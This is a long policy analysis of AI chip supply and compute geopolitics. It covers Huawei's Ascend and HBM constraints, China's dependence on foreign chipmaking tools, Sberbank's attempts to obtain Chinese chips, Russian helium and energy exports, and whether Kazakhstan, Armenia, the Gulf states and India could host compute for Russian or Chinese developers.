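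However, 11 million H100e in one year would be about four times all the compute that Chinese companies could use in spring 2026, including chips rented abroad. HBM controls therefore matter a great deal, even if smuggling could never close Huawei's gap with Nvidia.

### Who supplies the chipmaking machines?

China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025. Imports from Malaysia more than doubled from 2024, to $3.4 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third, to about $2 billion. An analyst quoted by Nikkei Asia, which analysed the customs data, attributes the rise mainly to American companies expanding their factories in Southeast Asia. Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore, and Lam Research is building large capacity in Malaysia.

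Southeast Asia is therefore not much of an alternative to American suppliers. US export rules can apply to machines made abroad with American technology, and Washington can pressure the companies directly. These three American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, more than the $11 billion that China imported from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia combined. Spare parts, servicing and machines made elsewhere probably account for part of the difference.

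Japan and the Netherlands are China's largest foreign sources of chipmaking tools by place of shipment. Between 2020 and 2025, China bought more than $42 billion of tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands. China provided 29 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 and more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's in its latest financial year, so both companies could lose a lot of revenue if controls tighten. South Korea is more important as a source of memory chips than of chipmaking tools. Samsung and SK Hynix run memory plants in China, but Chinese chipmakers don't control what those plants produce.

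Allied governments have copied only some American restrictions. A former US Commerce Department official told Nikkei Asia that blacklisted Chinese toolmakers can often use European and Japanese parts in place of the American ones they can't buy. The Match Act, part of the annual defence bill, is meant to close that gap. As introduced in April, it would press allies to align their controls and cover components, some older machines and shipments to companies such as SMIC and CXMT.

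Chinese firms have prepared for losing foreign supplies. In spring 2025 Wang judged that CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to keep operating through 2026 or 2027. Chipmakers also take parts from some machines to repair others. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. But Zakaria estimated in late 2025 that China could meet only about 15 per cent of its advanced etching needs and 5 to 10 per cent of its needs for deposition, the coating of wafers with thin layers of material.

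A wider break in the chip trade would hurt China more than the United States. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. It modelled a crisis over Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate covers all kinds of chips across the economy, so it doesn't mean that China's AI industry is 2.7 times as vulnerable. But it suggests that a complete break with foreign suppliers would seriously harm China, even if Huawei could keep making Ascend chips.

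### Could China catch up faster?

Chinese memory makers have often beaten expectations. CXMT, founded only in 2016, had 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue by the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM* attributes its rise to technology transfer, experienced recruits and patient state investors. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* cites a projection that China's DRAM capacity will reach about 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030.

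Epoch AI tested an even more generous assumption of 2 million wafers a month, with 30 per cent used for HBM. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That is still only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

CXMT may also run into a technical limit before then. Zakaria thinks it can make DRAM good enough for HBM4 with DUV machines, because Micron did, but that HBM4E and later versions will be difficult without EUV. SMIC would also struggle to make enough of the 5-nanometre logic dies that the best HBM4 uses as its base. CXMT could use a base die made on an older process, but the memory would be slower.

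SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers are planning large increases in 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre capacity. This won't help much in the short term, because there won't be enough memory to go with the extra logic dies. It will matter more once CXMT supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

Huawei's best way to compensate for weak chips is to connect more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Huawei already links 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will link up to 8,192. On paper, a full SuperPoD has as much computing power as about 4,100 Nvidia H100 chips, or 23 of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks.

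The comparison is too favorable to Huawei. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them do so at once. In a SuperPoD, data between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so the software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works. Chip supply also limits how many SuperPoDs Huawei can build. The 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects to have Chinese HBM would fill only 29.

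Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another to fit more transistors in the same area without shrinking them. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, from 2026, has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

Stacking large AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips, because large dies are more likely to have defects and produce far more heat. Both dies in a stack have to work, so if 70 per cent of phone dies are good, about half of the two-die stacks will be. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies are good, and fewer than 2 per cent of the stacks. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser logic in 2028.

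An EUV machine would remove the limit on SMIC's transistors, and China is making progress towards one. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported in October that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, had shown an EUV light source with a claimed 90 per cent of its parts made in China. It produces 15 watts, while commercial machines use 250 watts or more, so exposing each wafer would take too long for a fab to make chips at a useful rate. The source is still three to five years from mass production, and a complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer to within nanometres. China has an EUV prototype, but it had made no chips by August, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

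China's DUV machines are closer to commercial use. A Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion DUV systems, the most advanced kind of DUV, and a fab is testing them at 28 nanometres (DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)). James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. SMIC will therefore need its Dutch machines, and the parts to maintain them, for years.

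China could still train a frontier model on Chinese-made chips. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, whenever Huawei finishes them, would provide the computing power of about 120,000 H100e. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in three to four weeks, though they may not reach that speed with Huawei's CANN software. The factories that make the chips would also still depend on foreign machines. The chip shortage has a greater effect on developers' other uses of chips, especially running experiments and serving users.

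## What hardware, materials and energy can China and Russia supply to each other?

China is Russia's main supplier of electronics, but there seems to be no public confirmation that Huawei has delivered any Ascend AI chips there. Russia can offer gases, metals and energy in return. Of these, only helium would be hard for Chinese chipmakers to replace, mainly while Gulf supplies are at risk.

### Sberbank's search for Chinese chips

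Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, develops GigaChat, the country's flagship AI model. The bank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese chips, on a trip that coincided with Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing. While there, Gref told Russian state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, according to the Reuters correspondent Bryanski. Gref did not say which chips.

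A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive, in a November article that appears in AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). This is a single anonymous account, and Russian companies keep data centre information confidential, so a small delivery could have gone unnoticed.

In September, Gref explained why he wants the chips. He said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that Chinese companies were not short of computing capacity, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). He argued that developers who can run many experiments in parallel win, according to a report of the speech by Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station. Chinese developers would hardly agree that they have enough chips, but they have far more than Sberbank. The six-month estimate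 is Gref's own, and his bank competes in this field.

Some Chinese AI chips have reached Russian companies, at least for testing. In August, CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026) reported that Rubytech, a Russian maker of server systems, had run Russian language models on Chinese-made graphics processors, the kind of chip most widely used for AI. Such systems may go on sale in Russia in 2027, but industry participants don't expect them to replace Nvidia's chips on a large scale, according to Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026). In mid-November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* still described a chip "famine" among Russian companies.

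For now, Russian buyers mostly use American chips that arrive through intermediaries. Nvidia cards made up about 84 per cent of the AI accelerators sold in Russia in 2025, according to the Russian research firm TAdviser, cited in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. The most popular was the RTX 4060, a gaming card with about a tenth of the H100's memory. It can run small models but isn't much use for training large ones.

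The whole Russian market was worth 62.7 billion roubles (about $750 million) in 2025. Spending all of it on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at the recent price of about $37,000 each, would buy about 20,000 chips, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, and leave nothing for servers or buildings.

### How many Ascend chips would Russia need?

A cluster planned in neighbouring Kazakhstan gives a sense of scale. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 2,400 B300s. The number of 950DTs that would match them depends on the work:

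- For 4-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI rates a B300 at 6.75 times a 950, so Russia would need 16,200 chips.
- For 8-bit arithmetic, a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e and a 950 about half an H100e, so it would need 12,000.
- For moving data in and out of memory, a B300 is only twice as fast as a 950DT, so 4,800 would do.

Memory speed matters most when a model generates answers, so Sberbank could serve GigaChat's users with far fewer Huawei Ascend chips than it would need to train GigaChat's successor.

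The table uses the 8-bit figures to compare three Nvidia clusters with Huawei's expected 2026 output of 1.5 million Ascends, of which about 320,000 are 950DTs.

| Nvidia cluster to match | H100e | Ascend 950DTs needed | Share of all Ascends | Share of 950DTs | Cost at $37,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s in Russia's best-known pre-war machines | 1,400 | 2,800 | 0.2% | 0.9% | $104 million |
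| Freedom Holding's 2,400 B300s | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.8% | 3.8% | $444 million |
| Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s | 37,500 | 75,000 | 5% | 23% | $2.8 billion |

The clusters would probably take larger shares of Huawei's 950DTs than estimated, because Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is arriving later than Epoch AI assumed. If Huawei finishes only the 80,000 chips that use smuggled memory this year, the middle cluster would take 15 per cent of them and the largest would take nearly all.

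The middle cluster would still have more than four times the computing power of those pre-war machines. It would be about as powerful as the cluster INF Tech used in Indonesia, but far too small for a frontier training run. The equivalent Ascends would cost more than four times as much as Freedom Holding's 2,400 B300s, which would cost about $96 million at the $40,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes.

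Huawei could therefore multiply Russia's known training capacity without diverting much supply from its Chinese customers, but supplying a Russian frontier developer would be harder.

### Why the chips are hard to get

Chinese internet companies are ahead of Sberbank in the queue for Huawei's AI chips. ByteDance alone has committed $5.6 billion to the 950PR, the version with slower memory, while Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from all its AI chips in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by ServerNews. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Alibaba and Tencent are also buying, and American restrictions on rented chips give them all another reason to order from Huawei.

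Even so, Huawei sells some chips abroad. In November it began supplying both versions of the 950, and complete Atlas 950 systems, to South Korea (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее*). Huawei has to compete with Nvidia for South Korean customers, while Russian companies have few other suppliers, so Huawei can serve them later. South Korean customers can also pay through ordinary banks.

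Sberbank has been under full American blocking sanctions since 2022. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019 and has relatively little to lose from another penalty, but a Chinese bank that handles a payment from Sberbank to Huawei could lose its access to dollars. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *China and Russia* says that fear of secondary sanctions has dampened trade between the two countries, which fell by nearly 9 per cent in the first half of 2025. The service belongs to a NATO member that borders Russia, so it is hardly neutral, but it also reports that China and Russia have set up payment schemes that keep trade going. It adds that Chinese banks are negotiating agreements with sanctioned Russian banks, though these would begin once the sanctions are lifted.

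Western governments don't always carry out their threats against Chinese suppliers. In spring 2026 the European Union put the Chinese chipmaker Yangzhou Yangjie on its Russia sanctions list. About a month later the European Commission proposed a nine-month exemption, because European carmakers had warned that they could run out of chips within weeks. A bank that processes Sberbank's payments would not have this protection, because European factories don't depend on it.

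Programs written for Russia's Nvidia machines depend on CUDA, so moving them to Huawei's Ascend chips would also take work. Sberbank's engineers would have to replace the parts that call Nvidia's libraries, check that the new versions give the same numerical results, and rework how training is divided among thousands of chips. A small numerical error can ruin a training run weeks after it begins. Running a finished model is much easier, since a fault affects only a few answers. DeepSeek failed to train on Ascends even with help from Huawei's engineers, so Sberbank could not count on an easy move.

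Moscow also has political reasons for caution. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that the Kremlin would probably resist fully surrendering its sovereignty to Beijing. Once Sberbank had rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend chips, it would depend on Huawei for spare parts, updates and the next generation of chips, much as other developers depend on Nvidia.

Russian companies could avoid importing chips by renting them inside China. In 2026, after Ukrainian drones had targeted data centres and supercomputers in Russia, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. The cluster of 950DTs that opened in November in the southern Chinese city of Shantou sits beside a landing station for undersea cables and runs AI models that answer requests from foreign customers. ServerNews doesn't mention any Russian ones.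 The cluster is out of reach of Ukrainian drones, but a Russian customer would have to find a way to pay, and the operator could cut off the customer's access at any moment.

### Irtysh, Element and Russia's own chips

Russian companies have had more success with Chinese designs for general-purpose processors. Tramplin Electronics, a young Russian company, is marketing a processor called Irtysh, which it based on a design from the Chinese firm Loongson. In an AI server, this kind of processor prepares data and manages the machine, while the AI chips do nearly all the arithmetic. Irtysh could replace an Intel processor in a Russian AI server, but the server would still need AI chips from Nvidia or Huawei.

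Element, Russia's biggest chipmaker, has reportedly begun producing chips in China for Chinese carmakers. It is one of the few Russian companies to join a Chinese supply chain as a producer. Cars mostly use older, simpler chips, so the work does little to prepare Element for making AI processors.

Sberbank bought 41.9 per cent of Element in January 2026 for 27 billion roubles (over $300 million) and raised its stake to 49.8 per cent in the summer, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026). The company it used to buy the shares has become the United Microelectronics Company, through which the government wants to bring Russia's chip factories together and cover every stage of production. www1.ru's *Has Russia Lost in Microelectronics* (2026) gives the new company's budget as 1 trillion roubles. That is about $12 billion, roughly what Huawei expects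 to earn from AI chips in 2026 alone. The same source mentions a planned factory in Yekaterinburg, Karat, which is due to reach full capacity in 2027.

Russia is far behind in chipmaking. Its most advanced large chip plant, Element's Mikron, makes chips at about 90 nanometres and above. TSMC reached that stage around 2004. In 2025 a developer near Moscow completed a Russian lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a level leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s. Russia could not get from there to a modern AI chip within a few years on any plausible budget.

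Sberbank is also trying to compute with light. In a typical optical processor, the brightness of each beam represents a number. The chip weakens the beams by set amounts, which multiplies the numbers, and detectors add up the results. Light waves are hundreds of nanometres long, so the components can be much larger than modern transistors. Older factories can make them, which makes the technology attractive for a country with factories like Russia's.

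Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026) reported in June that the first prototype could perform more than a billion matrix multiplications a second, and that its optical core used over 30 per cent less energy than comparable electronics. The saving applies only to the core. The system still needs memory, and it uses energy to convert numbers into light and back.

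In late November, Sberbank presented a prototype that performs more than 1 trillion operations a second at 600 megahertz. That is about 1,700 operations per cycle, enough to multiply a list of 29 numbers by a 29 × 29 matrix. Large language models use matrices with thousands of rows. On paper, Sberbank would need about 2,000 of these prototypes to match one H100. The June and November figures use different units, so they don't show how much the design improved. Sberbank hopes to raise the speed of its optical operations to 10 gigahertz. At that speed, about 17 times November's, the chip would still be more than 100 times slower than an H100 unless Sberbank also made it larger.

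### What Russia can offer China

Russia has more to offer as a source of helium. Chipmakers blow helium behind a wafer during etching and coating because it carries heat away quickly and doesn't react with anything. Helium has few good substitutes in these steps. China produces only a small part of the helium it uses, and in recent years most of its imports have come from Qatar and Russia.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 put Qatar's helium supply at risk. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium and normally ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. Russia's main helium source, the Amur gas-processing plant, is close to the Chinese border. The plant was designed to produce 60 million cubic metres a year, also about a third of world output, but has run far below that level. The European Union banned imports of Russian helium in 2024, which left Russian producers with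 few large customers besides China.

The war gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy more Russian helium, although it is unclear how much they switched. They could also buy from the United States, the largest producer, or from smaller producers such as Algeria and Canada. Relying on American helium would leave them exposed to the government that already restricts their access to chips and chipmaking tools. Fabs can also recycle much of the helium they use. In normal times, China could probably manage without Russian helium by paying a higher price, but losing Russian and Qatari supplies at once would hurt its chipmakers.

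China now has little need for Russian neon. The lasers in SMIC's deep ultraviolet lithography machines run on a gas that is mostly neon. Before 2022, Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, partly from raw gas that Russian steelworks collected. But China makes more than half of the world's steel and has built its own plants to capture and purify neon.

Russia mines around 40 per cent of the world's palladium. Most palladium goes into catalytic converters for petrol cars, and chipmakers use small amounts for plating and wiring. South Africa mines about as much as Russia, and recyclers also recover some from scrapped cars. If Russian supplies stopped, China's chip industry could outbid carmakers for the little it needs.

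Russia's electricity exports to China are too small to affect Chinese AI. Russia sold China just under 5 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022, a record, and less than 1 billion in 2024, when Russia's Far East was short of power. China uses about 10 trillion a year, so even the record covered only about 0.05 per cent of demand. One billion kilowatt-hours a year is a steady 114 megawatts. If half of that reached the chips, it could run about 57,000 AI chips at 1,000 watts each, but China can easily generate that much power itself.

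Russia has little to spare. Putin told Sberbank's AI conference in November that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race.

Natural gas is a much larger trade. The two countries have signed a memorandum on a new pipeline, Power of Siberia 2, and Moscow expected to conclude the full contract within a year. The Estonian service thinks Russia will probably accept a discounted price to make up for some of its lost European sales. China would gain a supply that a naval blockade could not stop in a war over Taiwan. But Xi and Putin's talks in May 2026 produced no final details on a gas pipeline, according to a BBC headline listed in MERICS's *Xi's summits with Trump and Putin*. China gets only about 3 per cent of its electricity from gas, so the pipeline would help heating and industry more than data centres.

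### A joint bloc or a dependent customer?

Tom's Hardware suggests that Western controls may have helped create the Sino-Russian trading bloc they were meant to prevent. Maggard, who sees some support for this, thinks Moscow would like to build a parallel technology bloc with Beijing. He describes the two electronics industries as moving towards "greater mutual access", probably skewed in China's favour. Irtysh and Element's work in China fit that description. The Estonian service also reports much closer joint research, including on AI, robotics and satellite communications.

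The controls explain Russia's side of this better than China's. Mishel Kondi, another analyst at C4ADS, points out that Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, years before the American chip controls. China would build its own chip industry whether or not Russia wanted to buy from it.

The trade between them is also very unequal. China accounts for roughly a third of Russia's foreign trade, and Russia for about 4 per cent of China's. Sberbank needs Huawei far more than the reverse. Beijing could move Russian buyers up the queue for Huawei's Ascend chips, since a few thousand would make a large difference in Russia and a small one in China. There is no public sign that it has done so.

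Maggard expects cost to push Russia further towards China. He thinks its defence industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons, but that its civilian technology companies cannot afford enough to expand their computing power. Russia is therefore more likely to become a dependent customer of China than part of a joint bloc, although most of the AI chips Russians buy are still American.

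According to the Estonian service, each government also thinks the other might make a deal with Washington behind its back, and they consult often to reduce that risk. China has reason to want such a deal because American and allied companies make the memory and chipmaking machines it lacks, which Russia cannot supply. Openly selling Ascend chips to a sanctioned Russian bank would make the deal harder to get.

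## What could Kazakhstan, the Gulf states, India and others supply?

Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and India all do business with the United States as well as with Russia or China. They can offer electricity, capital or engineers, and they have a growing number of Nvidia chips. In principle they could host AI work for companies that can't buy those chips, but the United States attaches conditions to them. Kazakhstan is the most likely host for Russian companies, though there is no public evidence that any of its AI compute has gone to Russia.

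### Kazakhstan's Nvidia chips

Freedom Holding announced its cluster of up to 300 B300 servers in October 2026, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited Astana. AsiaOne reports that the group's founder, Timur Turlov, spoke of an investment of "hundreds of millions of dollars". With computing power equivalent to about 6,000 H100 chips, the cluster could repeat DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3 in under three weeks, but a run of 10^26 calculations would take about 16 months.

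Freedom Holding's order may be larger than 300 servers. Forbes.kz's *Freedom Holding заказал у NVIDIA чипы на $400 млн* (2026) reported on 8 December that it was worth more than $400 million. At the maker's prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, $400 million would buy about 22,600 H100e, nearly four times the capacity of 300 servers.

The cluster's power supply fits the smaller figure. Freedom has enlarged the first phase from 2 megawatts to about 4, according to PrimaMedia's *Freedom Holding Corp. Тимура Турлова*. An eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 4 megawatts could run about 285 servers, before accounting for cooling. Freedom may have also ordered chips for later phases, since it wants 25 megawatts in Astana by the end of 2027. It may also have paid more per chip or included networking in the price.

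Forbes.kz reports that the order is for Freedom's planned Sovereign AI Hub, a 100-megawatt site expected to cost about $2 billion. The hub is much less certain than the order. In a June filing, Freedom called the $2 billion a preliminary estimate, described its memorandum with Nvidia and the Kazakh government as nonbinding, and said it was still choosing a site, according to EconoTimes' *Freedom Holding Targets 2027 GPU Cloud Launch in Kazakhstan* (2026). Turlov now puts demand at twice the first stage's capacity, and the company says large customers would sign five-year leases (Stan (2026), in *Freedom Holding plans a $2bn Kazakhstan AI hub*). It has not named these customers or reported any signed leases.

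On 4 December the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Freedom and Turlov for securities fraud, alleging that the company failed to carry out some of its clients' orders for shares, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Freedom Holding Corp*. Freedom intends to fight the accusations in court, РБК's *Freedom Holding намерена оспорить обвинения SEC в суде* reports, though Turlov also hopes for a settlement. The lawsuit could make it harder for Freedom to borrow or raise equity, which is how it expects to fund much of the hub.

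Kazakhstan's largest AI project belongs to Firebird, an AI infrastructure company. According to ServerNews, Nvidia plans to invest in Firebird, which has a US licence to bring 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips to Kazakhstan. Firebird is working with Kazakhtelecom, the country's biggest telecoms operator, at Ekibastuz, a centre of coal-fired power generation.

The last column of this table shows how far each cluster would exceed the US threshold of 12 million TPP if Russian or Chinese companies used all of it.

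| Cluster | Chips | H100e | Status | Multiple of US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhtelecom, Astana and Almaty | 400 H200s, 480 B300s | 1,600 | Running | 3 |
| Freedom's first cluster | up to 2,400 B300s | 6,000 | Due in the first half of 2027 | 12 |
| Firebird and Kazakhtelecom, Ekibastuz | 45,000 Grace Blackwells | about 112,000 | Due in the third quarter of 2027 | at least 150 |

The chips Kazakhtelecom is already running have slightly more computing power than the A100s in Russia's best-known pre-war machines. The Ekibastuz cluster would have about 80 times as much, and could finish a run of 10^26 calculations in under four weeks. It would also have more computing power than Huawei's campus at Horinger.

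Kazakhstan mostly offers companies like Firebird power and space. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, cites energy, land and a developed digital economy (Korzhumbayev, *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure*). The Ekibastuz site is planned for 125 megawatts, and Firebird wants to reach about 500 in a second phase. The agreements are worth $10 billion according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website, but Stan (2026) describes that sum as a maximum in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*.

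### What Russian companies could use there

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended Sberbank's AI conference in Moscow on 26 November, a month after meeting Huang. He told Vladimir Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market and that Russian companies could rely on "our comprehensive assistance". He said Yandex was already Kazakhstan's biggest employer. In his reported remarks, he spoke about business in general and did not offer chips.

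Kommersant's sources say German Gref of Sberbank, who was born in Soviet Kazakhstan, regularly discusses AI with Tokayev. Sberbank did not comment. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said publicly whether it will move any services abroad.

Putin's decree on foreign data centres, signed on 2 November, made such a move easier, but mainly as an emergency measure. In October, drones damaged Yandex data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, and the company had to shut down the Sasovo and Vladimir sites completely. A shortage of spare capacity slowed the recovery, according to Antipov (2026), *10% российских ЦОДов уйдут в резерв*. Large internet companies had already asked for permission to use data centres in friendly countries after major failures.

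The decree allows this only temporarily. A government subcommission must approve a company's move after agreeing it with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Private data centres inside Russia must also reserve 10 per cent of their space and capacity for the state's use.

The government still has to write the detailed rules and reconcile them with a law that, since July 2025, has generally barred companies from using foreign databases when collecting Russians' personal data. The decree could help a Russian shop or bank stay online after an attack, but it is less useful to a developer who needs to know that the permission will last through months of training a large model abroad.

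The US threshold counts only the compute that embargoed customers use, so Freedom could rent Russian customers about 25 of its 300 servers without crossing it. Those servers' 200 chips, about 500 H100e, would add roughly a third to the compute of Russia's best-known pre-war machines and could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in less than eight months. Several unconnected operators could each rent out the same amount. These small rentals matter far more for Russia than for China because Russia has so little compute.

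Sberbank would find it harder to rent chips than most Russian companies, because it is under full American blocking sanctions. Freedom's parent company is incorporated in Nevada and listed on Nasdaq, so it must comply with those sanctions regardless of how many chips are involved. American sanctions already led Sberbank to sell its Kazakh subsidiary to a state holding company in 2022.

Servers could also leave Kazakhstan for Russia by road, since the two countries are in a customs union. A few dozen missing servers might go unnoticed for a while. But Firebird and Freedom both plan to buy many more chips, and a missing shipment would put their future licences at risk.

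### Armenia's licence

Armenia is in a similar position. It belongs to the same customs union as Russia and Kazakhstan and depends on Russia for most of its gas. Firebird has opened the first phase of an AI data centre there and plans to install more than 70,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. Those chips would be equivalent to at least 175,000 H100s.

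The title of *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that the project needed Washington's approval. US negotiators offered wider approvals for Nvidia chips as an inducement in the peace deal between Armenia and Azerbaijan, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026). A government that received its chips as part of a political bargain has a strong reason not to let Russian companies use them without Washington's consent.

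### The Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have much more money than Kazakhstan and larger plans for data centres. They also need US licences for advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each allocation equals about 87,500 H100e, nearly 15 times Freedom's first cluster.

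The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had been preparing for such requirements since at least April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The two companies signed an assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. It covers physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and customer identity checks. G42 later set up what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on how it receives, houses and gives access to American technology.

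A Chinese or Russian developer would have to get past several checks. The operator must identify the company behind an account before providing any compute, control who can enter the building or manage the machines, and report to the American side. These checks should work well against a large tenant using its own name, but a small customer behind a shell company is harder to catch. Outsiders can't judge how often the operators succeed because the audits are not public.

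G42 also had to loosen its ties with China. It began removing Huawei equipment from its systems and said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, which had included a stake in ByteDance. But the Gulf as a whole has not cut these ties. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. Alibaba has a Saudi cloud joint venture with the telecoms company STC and opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025. A Gulf government can keep Chinese companies away from its licensed Nvidia chips and still let them run ordinary cloud services in separate data centres.

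Gulf investors have also invested in Chinese technology companies. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai. Another Saudi state company, Alat, invested $2 billion in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Gulf money helps individual companies, especially start-ups, but they still can't use it to buy chips that the US government won't license. The investment would also have to be very large to add much to what China's big cloud companies already invest.

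Gulf capital has been harder for Russia to get. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that had invested alongside Russia's sovereign fund, paused new investment in Russia in March 2022. The UAE has been more useful to Russia as a place to register companies and to trade, including in goods Russia can't buy directly.

### Has the Gulf bought Huawei's AI chips?

No Gulf state is publicly known to have bought Huawei's AI chips in quantity. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia small numbers of its older Ascend 910B chips, probably in the low thousands, but had not completed any deals. The UAE had shown little interest.

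The small size of the offer helps explain this. Three thousand 910Bs would provide just under 1,000 H100e, about a ninetieth of what Washington authorised for G42 alone. A Gulf company would have put a much larger American supply at risk to get them. A small purchase could still be worthwhile for a buyer that wants to show Washington it has an alternative. Huawei has better chips now, but its Chinese customers are also queuing for those.

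### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 showed how exposed Gulf data centres are to attack. According to Amazon, drones hit two of its data centres in the UAE in the first days of the war, and a strike near another in Bahrain damaged it. A large AI cluster is an easy target because its location is known, it depends on outdoor cooling equipment, and it can stop working even if most of the chips survive.

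The war weakens the Gulf's main attraction as a host, its combination of cheap energy and political stability. Customers will probably want backup capacity elsewhere, and insurers will charge more. The war also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the oil and gas income that funds much of the region's investment.

The political effect is less clear. Attacks by Iran give Gulf governments a reason to stay close to the United States, which supplies much of their air defence. But they might conclude that hosting American companies makes them a target, and deal more with China to spread their risk. They have little scope to do this in AI, because China can't yet offer them a comparable number of chips.

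### India

India can import advanced chips more easily than Kazakhstan or the Gulf states. The US rule of November 2026 restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and added five more, as Morrison Foerster explain, but India is in none of them. An Indian company with no Chinese or Russian parent can generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. But it could rent only a small cluster to Chinese or Russian customers, because the November threshold applies in India too. By the end of 2025 the Indian government's AI programme had given the country's researchers and companies subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips.

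India already supplies technology to Russia, and the servers that Shreya Life Sciences exported are the best-known example. American and European officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. Indian exports of such goods reached $95 million that July, though the category covers much more than AI chips.

Russia and India also want to show that they can cooperate on AI itself. At the Moscow conference in November, an AI agent acting for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tonnes of a reagent from an agent acting for an Indian company, on a Sberbank platform. Chugueva (2026) reports in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* that the deal was worth about $320,000. The deal demonstrated software and involved no transfer of compute.

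India's AI industry benefits much more from ties to the United States than from ties to China or Russia. In late 2025, Google and Microsoft announced plans to invest together more than $32 billion in India, mostly in AI and cloud infrastructure. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI.

Washington has also shown that it will punish India over Russia. In August 2025 it put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, and it lifted the tariff in February 2026 after India promised to stop. India had resisted for months, which suggests that it won't simply follow American policy. But Russian oil saved India billions of dollars, and renting chips to Sberbank would bring in far less.

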